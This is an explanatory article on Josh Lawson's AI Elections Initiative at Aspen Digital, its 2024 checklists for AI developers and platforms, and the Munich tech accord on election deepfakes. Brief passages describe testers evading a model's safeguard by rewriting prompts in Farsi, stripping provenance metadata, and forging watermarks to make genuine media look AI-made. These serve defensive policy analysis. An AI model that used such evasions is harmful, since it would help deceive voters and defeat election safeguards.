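# Josh Lawson's proposals for AI company safeguards against election deepfakes and manipulation

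## Josh Lawson and his view of the risk to elections in early 2024

Josh Lawson is an American election lawyer who in 2024 ran the AI Elections Initiative at Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit policy organization in Washington. The initiative tried to prepare the United States for a presidential election in which almost anyone could use generative AI to produce convincing text, images, audio and video at little cost. Lawson described in his own statements what AI developers and platforms should do about this risk, and the initiative's advisory council did the same in three checklists in June 2024. AI developers build or offer generative AI models, and platforms are the social media and messaging services on which content spreads. Lawson later joined OpenAI, an AI developer.

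A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Hyperlocal voter suppression is the use of false messages about voting rules or conditions to keep people in one precinct, town or community from voting. Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* (2024), one of the council's checklists, gives the example of a text message claiming a six-hour wait at a particular elementary school. The liar's dividend is the benefit a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that fakes exist.

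Voter suppression of this kind is older than generative AI. Swenson (2024) recalled in *It seems like something from the far-off future* that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, had already fined two hoaxers $5 million. They had told people in predominantly Black areas that voting by mail could expose them to arrest, debt collection and forced vaccination.

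### From North Carolina to Meta

Lawson came to AI from election administration. He was the top lawyer at the North Carolina State Board of Elections, where he and the executive director, Kim Strach, worked to tighten election security and investigated politicians (Associated Press, 2019). The most consequential case concerned the state's 9th Congressional District. Strach led an investigation into absentee mail ballot fraud centered on one county, Bladen, and the board then called a new election for the congressional seat, according to the Charlotte public radio station WFAE. Lawson did not mention the case when he talked about AI in early 2024, but it makes his later attention to small places and small numbers of votes easier to understand.

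Lawson resigned over the board's 3–2 vote in May 2019 to replace Strach. Democrats controlled the board by then, and Strach had first become director under a Republican governor. WUNC's *A Conversation With Josh Lawson* (2019) introduced Strach as someone who had investigated both Democrats and Republicans. In his resignation letter, which WFAE quoted, Lawson told the board that it faced "real and growing threats to elections security, public trust, and the democratic process."

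Lawson was head of electoral and emerging risk at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, where he led policy and product work, according to his Aspen Institute biography. The biography also lists work as an editor at the White House and in private legal practice, and law degrees from the University of North Carolina and Duke. By the time he became director of AI and democracy at Aspen Digital, he had worked for a public body that oversees elections and for a company whose platforms carry false claims about them.

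### The AI Elections Initiative

Aspen Digital announced the initiative on 5 January 2024. Its statement, *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* (2024), focused as much on communication as on technology. It argued that election officials, technology companies, newsrooms and policymakers each had part of the relevant knowledge but were not sharing enough of it. Staff had interviewed more than 60 experts, and the statement listed nine risks, starting with "siloed expertise".

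Two of the nine help explain why so much of the later effort went into asking companies to act voluntarily. Aspen Digital judged that some major and mid-size platforms, having cut the trust and safety staff who write and enforce content rules, were unprepared for the volume and speed of AI-made material. States had passed varying stopgap rules, and Aspen Digital did not expect comprehensive federal regulation before the election. Weeks later, on 8 February, Swenson reported that Congress had still passed no law on AI in political campaigns, despite bipartisan attempts, with the general election nine months away.

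One remaining risk was that some people would fall for fakes while others stopped believing genuine information. The others were deepfakes that were increasingly hard to detect, cheap distribution at scale, messages tailored to a language group or a neighborhood, automated harassment of election officials, and AI-written malware. This is an institutional list. In his own public remarks from the same weeks, Lawson said a good deal about voters receiving false messages but little about harassment or malware.

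Aspen Digital listed the work's funders as the MacArthur, Packard, Skoll, Patrick J. McGovern and Pritzker family foundations, the organization Stand Together, and the individual donors Arjun Gupta and Laura and Gary Lauder. The project later made requests of AI developers and platforms, but none appear on this list. It still had ties to the industry through its advisory council, which included representatives of the technology sector, and through Tom Latkowski, a member of Lawson's small team who held a Google public policy fellowship.

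Aspen Digital described the council as non-partisan. Its chairs were Alondra Nelson, a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study; Klon Kitchen, a managing director at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies; and Kim Wyman, a former secretary of state of Washington. The council's publications are its own, not Lawson's personal statements.

In its first months, the initiative mostly held meetings. Latkowski (2024), in *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter*, reported that it had gathered 100 people from civic groups, universities and foundations in Miami. It had also briefed about 250 people at the winter conference of the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states. The initiative held a conference with Columbia University on 28 March and planned an invitation-only day with the investor Reid Hoffman on 25 April, for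 technology companies and investors to meet election officials and security experts. Lawson also spoke for the project at other events. AAAI (2024), the artificial intelligence research association, listed him as a panelist at a February workshop on credible elections. In May he moderated an online session, Aspen Digital's *Data, Democracy, and Decisions* (2024), with specialists from the Center for Democracy & Technology, the human rights group WITNESS and the voting rights group Public Wise.

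Lawson and Vivian Schiller, the head of Aspen Digital, also wrote for members of Congress. Their essay on generative AI and the 2024 elections was for a conference in Bellagio, Italy, that 22 members attended in April. It appears among the expert readings in Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On a web page with nearly the same title, Aspen Digital acknowledged that experts disagreed about how new the problem was. Some thought that generative AI merely gave familiar bad actors better tools. Others expected its speed, scale and sophistication to dramatically erode trust in democratic institutions.

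### The interview of 1 February 2024

Lawson partly agrees with both sides of that disagreement. His fullest statement from these months is in *Preparing for the AI Election Impact*, an interview with Peabody (2024) in which Schiller and Latkowski also took part. The Aspen Institute published it on 1 February.

Lawson hoped that as people learned that deepfakes exist, they would eventually treat them like spam: "around, annoying, but not alarming." He expected this to take time because AI-made content would be more persuasive than the false messages voters already knew.

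Lawson's comparison of deepfakes to spam is useful but incomplete. People live easily with spam partly because they have learned to recognize it, and partly because email services filter out most of it before anyone reads it. Lawson's comparison relies on people learning to recognize deepfakes. He did not think a dependable filter for them would exist by November.

For the 2024 elections, Lawson was less worried about deepfakes going unchecked in the presidential race than in county and town races. Reporters who want the story and campaign staff who want to protect their candidate have the motive and the means to expose a fake recording of a presidential candidate. Local races have few such people. Because local journalism has declined, a deepfake may circulate without any reporter examining it, and a candidate with a small campaign may not manage to correct the record before election day.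 By this reasoning, the danger of a deepfake depends more on whether there are people to challenge it than on its technical quality.

Lawson's worry about the presidential race was the liar's dividend. As voters hear more about fakes, a leading candidate can dismiss a real and damaging recording as AI-generated, and a confused public can't tell whether that is true. Voters then fall back on gut instinct, and a candidate caught doing something disgraceful faces no consequences. Schiller said in the same interview that AI was already being used in elections abroad, both to fabricate statements and as an excuse to dismiss real embarrassments. Schiller mentioned Slovakia and Argentina but didn't say which had happened in which country. These remarks show that the concern was not purely hypothetical, but not how often the excuse worked.

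A public that dismisses suspicious recordings, as it dismisses spam, also finds it easier to dismiss real ones. Lawson was aware of this and said that healthy skepticism should not be allowed to "snowball into broad distrust of facts." He did not explain how voters could stay skeptical without coming to distrust facts, other than by consulting trustworthy sources.

His other main concern for the near term was hyperlocal voter suppression, which can affect even large contests. He pointed out that the largest races are often decided by small changes in turnout in a few key places, so someone could affect a presidential result by keeping some voters at home in the right counties. Generative AI makes it easy to write a different message for each of those places, and the sender can deliver it by text message, which escapes most detection. Fact-checkers, researchers and a platform's own staff can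 at least see a false public post, whereas a text message may be seen only by the voter who receives it.

Lawson also expected AI translation to let propagandists target voters who do not speak English, in languages that most bad actors could not previously use. He expected decoy news sites too, and floods of misleading content during a crisis such as violent unrest or a disputed result. Two months later, Aspen Digital's *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024), an account of the Columbia conference, repeated the points about local suppression, non-English speakers and decoy sites. These were a practitioner's forecasts, and Lawson offered no figures for them.

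### The New Hampshire robocall

There had already been a real case when Lawson gave the interview. Before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January, thousands of residents, mostly registered Democrats, received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Swenson reported that the message falsely suggested that anyone who voted in the primary could not vote in November.

The episode fits Lawson's account quite well. The calls faked the voice of the most prominent politician in the country, and they were exposed quickly. Within two weeks of the primary, the state's attorney general announced that investigators had traced them to a Texas company, and a task force of attorneys general from all 50 states sent that company a warning. A cloned voice of a county commissioner would hardly have drawn the same response. But the calls had already reached their targets by then, and because they came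 by telephone, no social media platform could label or remove them. The campaign covered a whole state, so it was not strictly hyperlocal, but the technique would work just as well on one town.

On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on junk calls. Callers who break that law risk fines of more than $23,000 per call, and recipients can sue. Lawson told Swenson that voters should still prepare for personalized spam by phone, text and social media. The worst offenders, whom he called "true dark hats," already know they are breaking the law and would "continue to rattle the cages and push the limits." Penalties deter a company with a name and an address much more than an anonymous or foreign operator.

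### Why the diagnosis led to trusted sources and coordination

Lawson told Peabody that deepfake detection technology was still developing and that reliable tools were unlikely to arrive before the November 2024 election. Such tools estimate from the content alone whether an image, video or recording is AI-made. Lawson's remedies follow from his expectation that they would not be ready. When Meta announced in February that it would label AI-generated images on its platforms, it noted that some AI-made content could avoid detection, according to Latkowski's summary. Detection would also have done nothing about a plain text message with a false polling time, which would be just as harmful if a human had written it.

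If nobody can reliably identify fakes, the alternative is to make accurate information easier to find. Lawson asked civil society and social media companies to "redouble efforts to boost trusted community voices" and factual reporting. He wanted election officials to keep investing in the places where voters look up when, where and how to vote, so that people who receive a strange message know where to check it. He thought journalists had to report on AI without giving the people misusing it a wider audience. When HuffPost made its own deepfakes of Biden and Donald Trump to demonstrate the technology, he gave voters similar advice, which Latkowski summarized as turning to trusted sources to verify what they see.

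This approach depends on institutions that people trust, but the interview opens with Schiller's observation that trust in them was at a record low and that local news had collapsed over the previous 15 years. The communities most exposed to an unchecked local deepfake are thus likely to be those with the fewest trusted outlets to correct it. Lawson's inclusion of "community voices" partly addresses this problem, since a church or a neighborhood group can pass on correct information where no newspaper survives. Timing is also a problem, because a voter who hears about a six-hour line on election day and stays home may never check the claim. For that reason, his advice that officials become a familiar source before the false message arrives is probably the strongest part of the program.

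Coordination was also a problem. States, counties and municipalities run American elections, so no single body sets policy for them. Lawson made the same point about technology in his closing answer, noting that new companies keep changing the field. A county clerk may be the first to hear of a false text message and have no contact at the company whose tool produced it. The initiative was meant to provide those contacts. Lawson also wanted it to focus everyone on the most critical risks, because officials with months to prepare had "no time to chase red herrings."

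In these early statements, Lawson was much more specific about officials, journalists and voters than about companies. He spoke of "tech companies" and "social media" in general terms, and in the February interview he did not ask AI developers to make any particular change to their models or their rules for users. The advisory council made detailed requests of that kind in June.

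## The June 2024 recommendations to AI developers and platforms

The advisory council published its recommendations as three short checklists in June 2024, about five months before the presidential election. One covers hyperlocal voter suppression. Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* covers deepfakes, and its *Language-Based Influence Operations* covers the use of AI translation to mislead voters in languages other than English. Each checklist describes a risk, gives examples of misuse and lists actions for news media and civic groups, election administrators, social media, messaging services and AI developers.

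### Whose recommendations they are

Each checklist names the council as its author and none names Lawson. Aspen Digital's announcement quotes only the three chairs. But the risks closely match those Lawson had described as head of the initiative. In Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* (2024), for example, he predicted that AI would soon be able to hold a live phone conversation with a voter and give false information about that voter's polling place. The council includes interactive robocalls among its examples of misuse.

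The council's advice fits poorly with Lawson's own on at least one point. According to WRAL's *'Are we ready?'* (2024), he wanted a broad effort to raise awareness of how to spot AI-generated misinformation. The council told journalists and civic groups to avoid "spot-the-deepfake" narratives, because AI was improving rapidly and such stories could overwhelm people or make them unhealthily suspicious.

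Besides the chairs, Aspen Digital listed 33 council members. Six worked for AI companies or platforms: Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic, Becky Waite of OpenAI, David Vorhaus of Google, Ginny Badanes of Microsoft, Justin Erlich of TikTok and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Nobody from Meta, Lawson's former employer, was on the list. Most of the others came from universities, foundations and advocacy groups. Aspen Digital credited the council as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell which requests the company staff shaped.

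### What the council asked of AI developers

The most basic request was that companies prohibit hyperlocal voter suppression in their usage policies, which set out what users may do with their AI systems. A written rule gives the developer grounds to refuse a request or close an account, but it must be enforced to prevent misuse. *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) explains how developers can enforce such rules. An input classifier checks the user's prompt for violations, and an output classifier checks the generated text, image or sound before the user receives it.

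The council also asked developers to combat deceptive use of public figures' faces and voices, for example by rejecting requests to modify images or videos of them. The system must then recognize the person from a name in the prompt or from the uploaded picture, which is feasible for a president but much harder for a county commissioner. Harper recommends a "civic graph", a record of candidates and other political figures who should trigger enforcement, and warns that keeping such lists current is a full-time job. The measure is therefore likely to be weakest in the local races that worried Lawson most.

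Blanket refusal also blocks satire. WRAL described a website that imitated the voice of Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, reading absurd quotes. Todd Stiefel, the Democratic donor behind the site, defended it as comedy and said it made the joke clear to visitors. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a later compromise on a related problem, in which the system produces cartoons instead of realistic pictures when users request images of election interference.

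The council wanted chatbots that answer questions about voting to link to an official source and remind users to verify the answer there. Registration deadlines and polling places change, and a chatbot's training data may be months old. Harper prefers state and local election websites to third-party services such as Vote.org, which can struggle to keep up with every jurisdiction. This measure's advantage over the others is that the developer does not have to identify anyone with bad intentions, but it helps only voters who ask.

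Another recommendation was that developers make sure answers about elections did not differ by language. They could test this by asking the same questions in several languages and comparing the answers and links. Harper cites a model trained to redirect users who sought information about joining the Islamic State. Testers got around the safeguard by writing the same prompts in Farsi.

The council also asked developers to check whether their systems could detect a spike in outputs about voting rules or voting sites, or a request for many variations on such content. Software could compare the current number of outputs with the usual level and alert an investigator. Honest questions about voting also surge just before an election, so volume alone is a weak signal. Hundreds of nearly identical messages, each naming a different school, would be a much stronger signal. The council also suggested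 watching for high rates of translation requests. But in the same checklist it encouraged officials and newsrooms to translate their own material, so an investigator would still need to look at the content.

When a fake does get out, the council wanted trusted partners and platforms to have a direct way to report it to the developer whose model may have produced it. The developer can then act against the responsible account if it can find that account. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes one way to find it, in which the developer keeps records linking each output to a user. Such records raise privacy concerns, and they do not exist if the user ran an open model on a home computer.

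Finally, the council asked developers to assess how new products might affect an election already under way, and to invest appropriately in staff who enforce their rules. For instance, a company planning to release a voice-cloning tool in October would consult outsiders about possible misuse and restrict or delay the tool if necessary. The council set no threshold for delay, so the company selling the product decides.

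### What it asked of platforms

Platforms can use classifiers that predict whether a post will go viral to decide what their staff should review first. The council pointed out that these classifiers may never flag a false claim about one polling place, which can do all its damage among a few hundred people. It suggested sweeps of content from or about sensitive election jurisdictions, and AI tools that follow a claim as its wording changes. It also wanted dedicated channels through which election officials could report false claims about voting.

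The council also made more familiar requests. It asked platforms to elevate reliable election sources in people's feeds, label content that is probably AI-made and check whether their enforcement worked in every language. It asked messaging services to prohibit local voter suppression, warn users about false messages and consider limits on how often new accounts can post.

### How provenance metadata, watermarks and detection tools work

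A platform can label AI-made files only if it can identify them. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records its origin and edits. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how the standard works. A camera or image generator attaches a manifest to the file and adds a cryptographic signature. The manifest may state that AI produced the file. Software can later check the signature, which becomes invalid if someone tampers with the manifest.

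The simplest way to defeat the system is to remove the manifest. Screenshots and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Because the system is also optional, a missing manifest doesn't show whether a picture is real.

A manifest that survives can still mislead, because its signature identifies the signer but does not establish that the picture is truthful. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found security flaws in the standard. The standard does not require programs that verify signatures to check whether a manufacturer has revoked a compromised certificate. A researcher got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid.

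Genuine election material can fail the check too. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

A watermark is a signal embedded in AI output itself that software can later read to identify the output as AI-made. An encoder makes changes to the image or sound that are too small for people to notice, and a matching decoder looks for them. The signal can survive a screenshot, which is why OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would add Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA metadata. But AI image editing can weaken a watermark, and *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends treating such editing as a stress test for any watermark.

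Attackers can also forge watermarks. Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, explained in TRAILS's *How Can Government Fight Back Against Disinformation?* that adding a small amount of noise to a real image can make software flag it as watermarked. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack because it makes genuine content appear AI-made, or the other way around. It could considerably strengthen the liar's dividend. A candidate's supporters could put a false watermark on a damaging but genuine recording, then cite the watermark as proof that the recording is fake.

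Young and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, so that the watermark leads back to the signed manifest if someone has stripped the manifest from the file. But only 20 of the 60 combinations the Microsoft team modeled gave high-confidence results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

Detection tools don't need cooperation from the company whose model made the file, so they are appealing for identifying output from open models that add no marks. But they have trouble with output from unfamiliar models. Harper reports that OpenAI's tool identified 98% of images from its own DALL-E generator but only 5–10% from a competitor such as Midjourney. Feizi warned that such tools also flag many genuine files as fake.

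These measures work best for images, audio and video. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata can accompany text only in certain formats, such as Office documents and PDF files. Paraphrasing can weaken a text watermark, and detection performs worse on short passages.

### Did Lawson or the council call for watermarks?

The checklists mention C2PA only once, in the advice to social media. The council suggested that during a crisis platforms might use C2PA metadata, among other signals, to elevate civic content that appears authentic. It did not ask AI developers to add provenance metadata or watermarks to what their models produce. This is a gap because the council also asked platforms to label AI-made content, and platforms cannot use metadata or watermarks to identify that content unless developers add them.

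The council did not explain the omission. It may have thought the request unnecessary because many AI developers had joined the accord, a voluntary agreement announced in Munich in February 2024 that included work on provenance methods. The council also gave much of its attention to text messages, where watermarks are of little use. Neither reason would justify leaving the request out of the deepfake checklist.

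Lawson does not appear to have called for watermarks elsewhere. He did not do so in his interviews with Peabody, NPR (the report that Michigan Public carried) or WRAL. He told both NPR and WRAL, as he had told Swenson, that rules would not stop the most determined bad actors. His silence on watermarks is consistent with that view, since such people would probably choose a tool that doesn't add one, but it is not evidence that he opposed them.

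### A false text about Peace Elementary

The council's checklist includes this false text message: "Voters are waiting six hours at Peace Elementary." Using a chatbot to write it would violate the usage policy, and an input classifier may catch a prompt that states the purpose, but a careful user would leave the purpose out. An honest election official might want to send the same message when the wait really is six hours, and the chatbot has no information about the line. The sender could also type the eight words without AI.

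AI becomes more useful to the sender when the plan covers 200 schools and several languages. The developer also has its best chance of detecting the plan at this scale, because a request for 200 versions of a message about long lines fits the pattern the council wanted developers to look for. If an investigator sees the alert in time, the developer can close the account before any texts go out. The sender can avoid this by dividing the work among several chatbots or running an open model.

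Once the sender has the text, the AI developer can do little to stop its use. Social media companies do not see it if it is sent as an ordinary phone message. Limits on new accounts might slow the sender on a messaging app, but the checklists have no separate section for telephone carriers. Neither C2PA metadata nor a watermark would help with eight words of plain text.

A voter who doubts the message can ask a chatbot, which should link to the official election website. The link helps if the county posts current waiting times there. For voters who would never check, the council's advice to officials matters more. The council asked officials to promote early voting, include a .gov link in any text they send, and prepare a plan for quickly alerting local news and community leaders. Voters who know that official texts include a .gov link have a reason to distrust texts without one.

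Some recipients may post a screenshot in a neighborhood group. A classifier for viral posts would probably miss it, but a search of posts about the county might find it. An election official could also report it to the platform and alert the AI developer. If the developer keeps records, it could search them for the school's name and close the account that requested the message. This would hinder the sender's next attempt, but the first message would already have reached its targets.

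### The Center for Democracy & Technology's longer list

Harper wrote the recommendations for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, which published them in July 2024. CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, was a member of Aspen Digital's council. The 22 recommendations address only AI developers and go well beyond the checklists.

| Subject | Council's checklists, June 2024 | Harper, July 2024 |
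|---|---|---|
| Voter suppression | Prohibit in usage policy | Prohibit in usage policy |
| Fakes of public figures | Combat deceptive use of face and voice | Prohibit deceptive realistic depictions; do not release voice-cloning tools |
| Political campaigning | No request | Prohibit, at least in the short term |
| Voting questions | Link to official sources, in every language | Direct users to official sources; test answers in several languages |
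| Spikes in outputs about voting | Review monitoring | No separate request |
| Watermarks and metadata | No request to AI developers | Add both to images, video and audio |
| Transparency reports | No request | At least quarterly in major election years |
| Usage data | No request | Give researchers access |

Harper saw watermarks as one way to limit the unintended spread of false content. He did not present them as a full solution, since people can strip them and many models do not add them. His modest claim is easier to defend because someone who shares a fake in good faith has no reason to remove the mark.

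The stricter prohibitions have drawbacks. Harper acknowledged that AI could help a challenger with little money compete against a well-funded incumbent, but wanted developers to prohibit campaign uses until researchers understood them better. His minimum definition of political figures covers national and statewide candidates and officeholders, so it leaves out candidates in the mayoral races Lawson had mentioned to NPR. The recommendation against releasing voice-cloning tools would protect local candidates but also deny the tools to everyone else.

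The most important difference is access to usage data. Harper wanted researchers to be able to verify independently that companies enforce their election policies, and proposed that users donate their own data. Users could add it to a collection open to vetted researchers, send it to a particular researcher through a software interface, or share it through a browser extension that the company tolerates. People who use AI to suppress votes will not volunteer their data, so donations could show how a chatbot answers ordinary voters but would reveal little about covert abuse. Harper's proposed transparency reports would reveal more about such abuse because they would include the number of prohibited requests and the error rates of the company's classifiers.

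### Advice that companies can accept

One objection to the checklists is that nobody can verify whether a company has "considered" something. The word appears in six of the requests to companies, though only one, about translation, is addressed to AI developers. Phrases such as "appropriate investment" are just as vague. Just Security similarly criticized the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks for progress. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) went further, concluding that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation and external oversight. Larry Norden, a senior director at the center, had been on the council.

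Outsiders can check several of the council's requests without the company's help, for example by reading its usage policy or by asking its chatbot where to vote and repeating the question in Vietnamese. But they cannot check whether a developer watches for spikes, reviews the risks of new products or employs enough staff. Firmer wording alone would not have made those requests checkable.

There is still a good case for modest requests, because companies were more likely to adopt them in time to protect voters. In June 2024 the council had no power over companies, and Congress was unlikely to act before the November election. A company could add a rule or a link in those few months, but it would probably have resisted a demand to withhold a product or turn away political customers. Company staff could also tell the council what was practical.

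This argument justifies making gentle requests, but not failing to ask companies to report what they had done. A short public statement before the election would have taken little effort and given election officials something to hold them to. Voluntary promises also need renewal. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Harper was again asking platforms to take up the election safety commitments they had made in 2024.

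## The Munich accord: what companies promised and whether they kept it

When the council published its checklists in June 2024, many of the companies it addressed had already made their own promises. Twenty technology companies announced the accord on 16 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. Signing was voluntary, the agreement had no enforcement mechanism, and the commitments ran only through 2024.

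### What the companies agreed to do

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials or other key figures look, sound or act, or give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The accord applies to AI models open to the public and to large social media and publishing platforms. It excludes research demos and products meant mainly for businesses.

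The companies made eight commitments:

1. Develop technology that identifies realistic AI-made images or certifies where content came from, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to AI-made audio, video and images.
2. Assess their AI models for the risk of deceptive election content.
3. Seek to detect such content on their platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect.
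5. Share good practice with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support public awareness, for example through education campaigns.

The accord's wording is so loose that a company that seeks to detect fakes keeps its promise even if it misses most of them. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, pointed out that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told them that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies." O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped attract such a varied group, which included X, where Elon Musk had sharply cut the content moderation teams.

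The other signatories at the launch included AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, as well as the chip designer Arm. Seven more joined later: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists all 27 signatories. Neither Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, nor Hugging Face is on the list, although a Hugging Face employee sat on Aspen Digital's council.

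### How the accord compares with the checklists

| Subject | Council's checklists | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| False text messages about voting | Covered | Not covered |
| Usage policy | Prohibit hyperlocal voter suppression | No specific prohibition |
| Fakes of public figures | Combat deceptive use of face and voice | Take reasonable precautions; seek to detect and address fakes on platforms |
| Watermarks and metadata | No request to AI developers | Work toward adding them |
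| Official voting information | Link to it | No commitment |
| Languages other than English | Compare answers and enforcement across languages | No commitment |
| Spikes in outputs about voting | Review monitoring | No commitment |
| Reports of fakes | Direct channels for trusted partners and election officials | Reporting by the public, as one option |
| Risk assessment | Before new products launch during an election | For all models covered, with no timing |
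| Enforcement staff | Appropriate investment | No commitment |
| Public reporting | No request | Some form of transparency |

The accord's most serious omission for Lawson's purposes is text. It does not cover a chatbot-written message saying that a polling place has closed, because the message contains no audio, video or image. Two weeks before the signing, Lawson told Peabody that text messages were a likely route for this kind of suppression, but no telephone carrier signed the accord. The commitments on detection and response cover only content intended for public distribution, so they also exclude private messages.

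The New Hampshire robocall did meet the definition, since it faked Biden's voice, but no signatory's platform carried it.

The accord is harder to apply to false claims about waiting times. Suppose someone posts an AI-made photograph of an enormous line outside Peace Elementary, the polling place in the council's example. The photograph doesn't fake a candidate or an official, and a long wait doesn't change when, where or how anyone may lawfully vote. On a strict reading, the accord doesn't cover the photograph, although it could keep as many people at home as a false polling date.

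The accord was stronger on provenance than the checklists were. AI developers promised to work toward marking their output, and the text suggests that platforms could use those marks to find AI-made content.

Several companies also had rules that went further than the accord. OpenAI prohibited users from misrepresenting voting processes, and Anthropic prohibited false information about election laws, in text or any other form. These rules gave voters more protection than the accord's definition suggests, but either company could have dropped its rule on text without breaking the agreement.

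### Aspen Digital's position

Lawson does not appear to have commented publicly on the accord. Its signatories include Meta, his former employer, and OpenAI, where he leads product policy work according to Stanford Law School's *Josh Lawson*, but the companies' signatures are not evidence of his own opinion.

In its recap of the 2024 elections, Aspen Digital counted the accord among the "notable steps" that companies had taken "with the encouragement of Aspen and others." It was praising the companies for signing the accord, not for anything they did to carry out their promises. The recap did not explain what the encouragement was. The AI Elections Initiative was six weeks old when the companies signed, and the checklists came out four months later, so the council's detailed requests cannot have shaped the text.

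### The dispute over voluntary promises

Free Press, a digital rights group, dismissed the accord as "more empty promises," Common Dreams reported. Its senior counsel, Nora Benavidez, argued that technology companies make vague pledges before every election and then don't fully keep them. She wanted content moderation with human review, labels and enforcement. Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the accord but called it insufficient. She asked AI companies to support laws against political deepfakes and to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video, until adequate safeguards existed.

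The economic think tank Bruegel defended the companies' approach in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), which called the critics' complaints about vagueness and the lack of enforcement "valid, but also beside the point." It argued that nobody could yet set out a complete solution, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. Companies that already had staff and research could intensify their work at once, while those without them could at least exchange good practice and be open about what they were doing.

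Bruegel was probably right about the timing. But if even the least prepared companies could be open about their work, the accord could have required all of them to report on the same questions by the same date. Because it did not, Benavidez's prediction was hard to test. Gilbert's demand is easier to check in the case of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model. In September 2024 OpenAI still limited Sora to small research previews, though it did not give elections as the reason.

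### What the companies reported

The signatories had three main opportunities to report on their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask them how they were carrying out the accord. In September updates appeared on the accord's website. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information.

According to the Brennan Center, 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information. Adobe told him that it considered detection tools not yet accurate enough and was concentrating on provenance, which matches Lawson's expectation that reliable tools would not arrive before the election. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe how they would find it. Snap did not try to detect AI-made content and instead applied the same election rules to every post. The Brennan Center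 gave Snap only partial credit for detection, but such rules suit false voting information well, because the harm does not depend on how it was made.

AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) includes statements from 14 companies, just over half of the signatories, although the Brennan Center put the share at less than half. Some statements are quite specific. ElevenLabs reported that it could trace a recording to the account that made it, and that it was expanding the tools that blocked clones of major candidates' voices. It had also released a classifier that let anyone check whether a clip was made with its tools. OpenAI was adding C2PA metadata to all images made with DALL·E 3, and Anthropic had tested its models before elections in countries including India, Mexico and South Africa. These are real measures, but blocking clones of major candidates' voices does not protect most of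 the local candidates Lawson worried about.

Truepic, which makes software for recording authenticated pictures and video, described a tool that could help against the liar's dividend. Campaigns and newsrooms could use it to sign their own recordings, so that they would be hard to dismiss as fake. This is useful for a speech or an official statement, but it would rarely help with the recording a candidate most wants to deny, because someone who secretly records a candidate is unlikely to use a campaign's signing app.

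Other updates were less relevant or less encouraging. LG AI Research described a chatbot for its corporate group's employees, although the accord excludes business products. Meta announced it was moving its "AI info" label into a menu for posts that had only been edited with AI. Some deepfakes are edits of this kind, so the change, less than two months before the US election, made their labels harder to see.

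### The Brennan Center's scores

In February 2025 the Brennan Center published an evaluation based on all three rounds. Its staff rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met by each company. They also used "not met" when a company reported nothing, and "not applicable" when a commitment was irrelevant to a company's products. They based each company's final score on its best rating from the three rounds. They accepted the companies' claims without verifying them.

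The table adds up the final ratings in the Brennan Center's scoresheet.

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to identify or certify content | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Assessing models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 3. Detection on platforms | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Addressing detected content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Cooperation across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
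| 6. Transparency to the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7. Consulting outside experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 8. Public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

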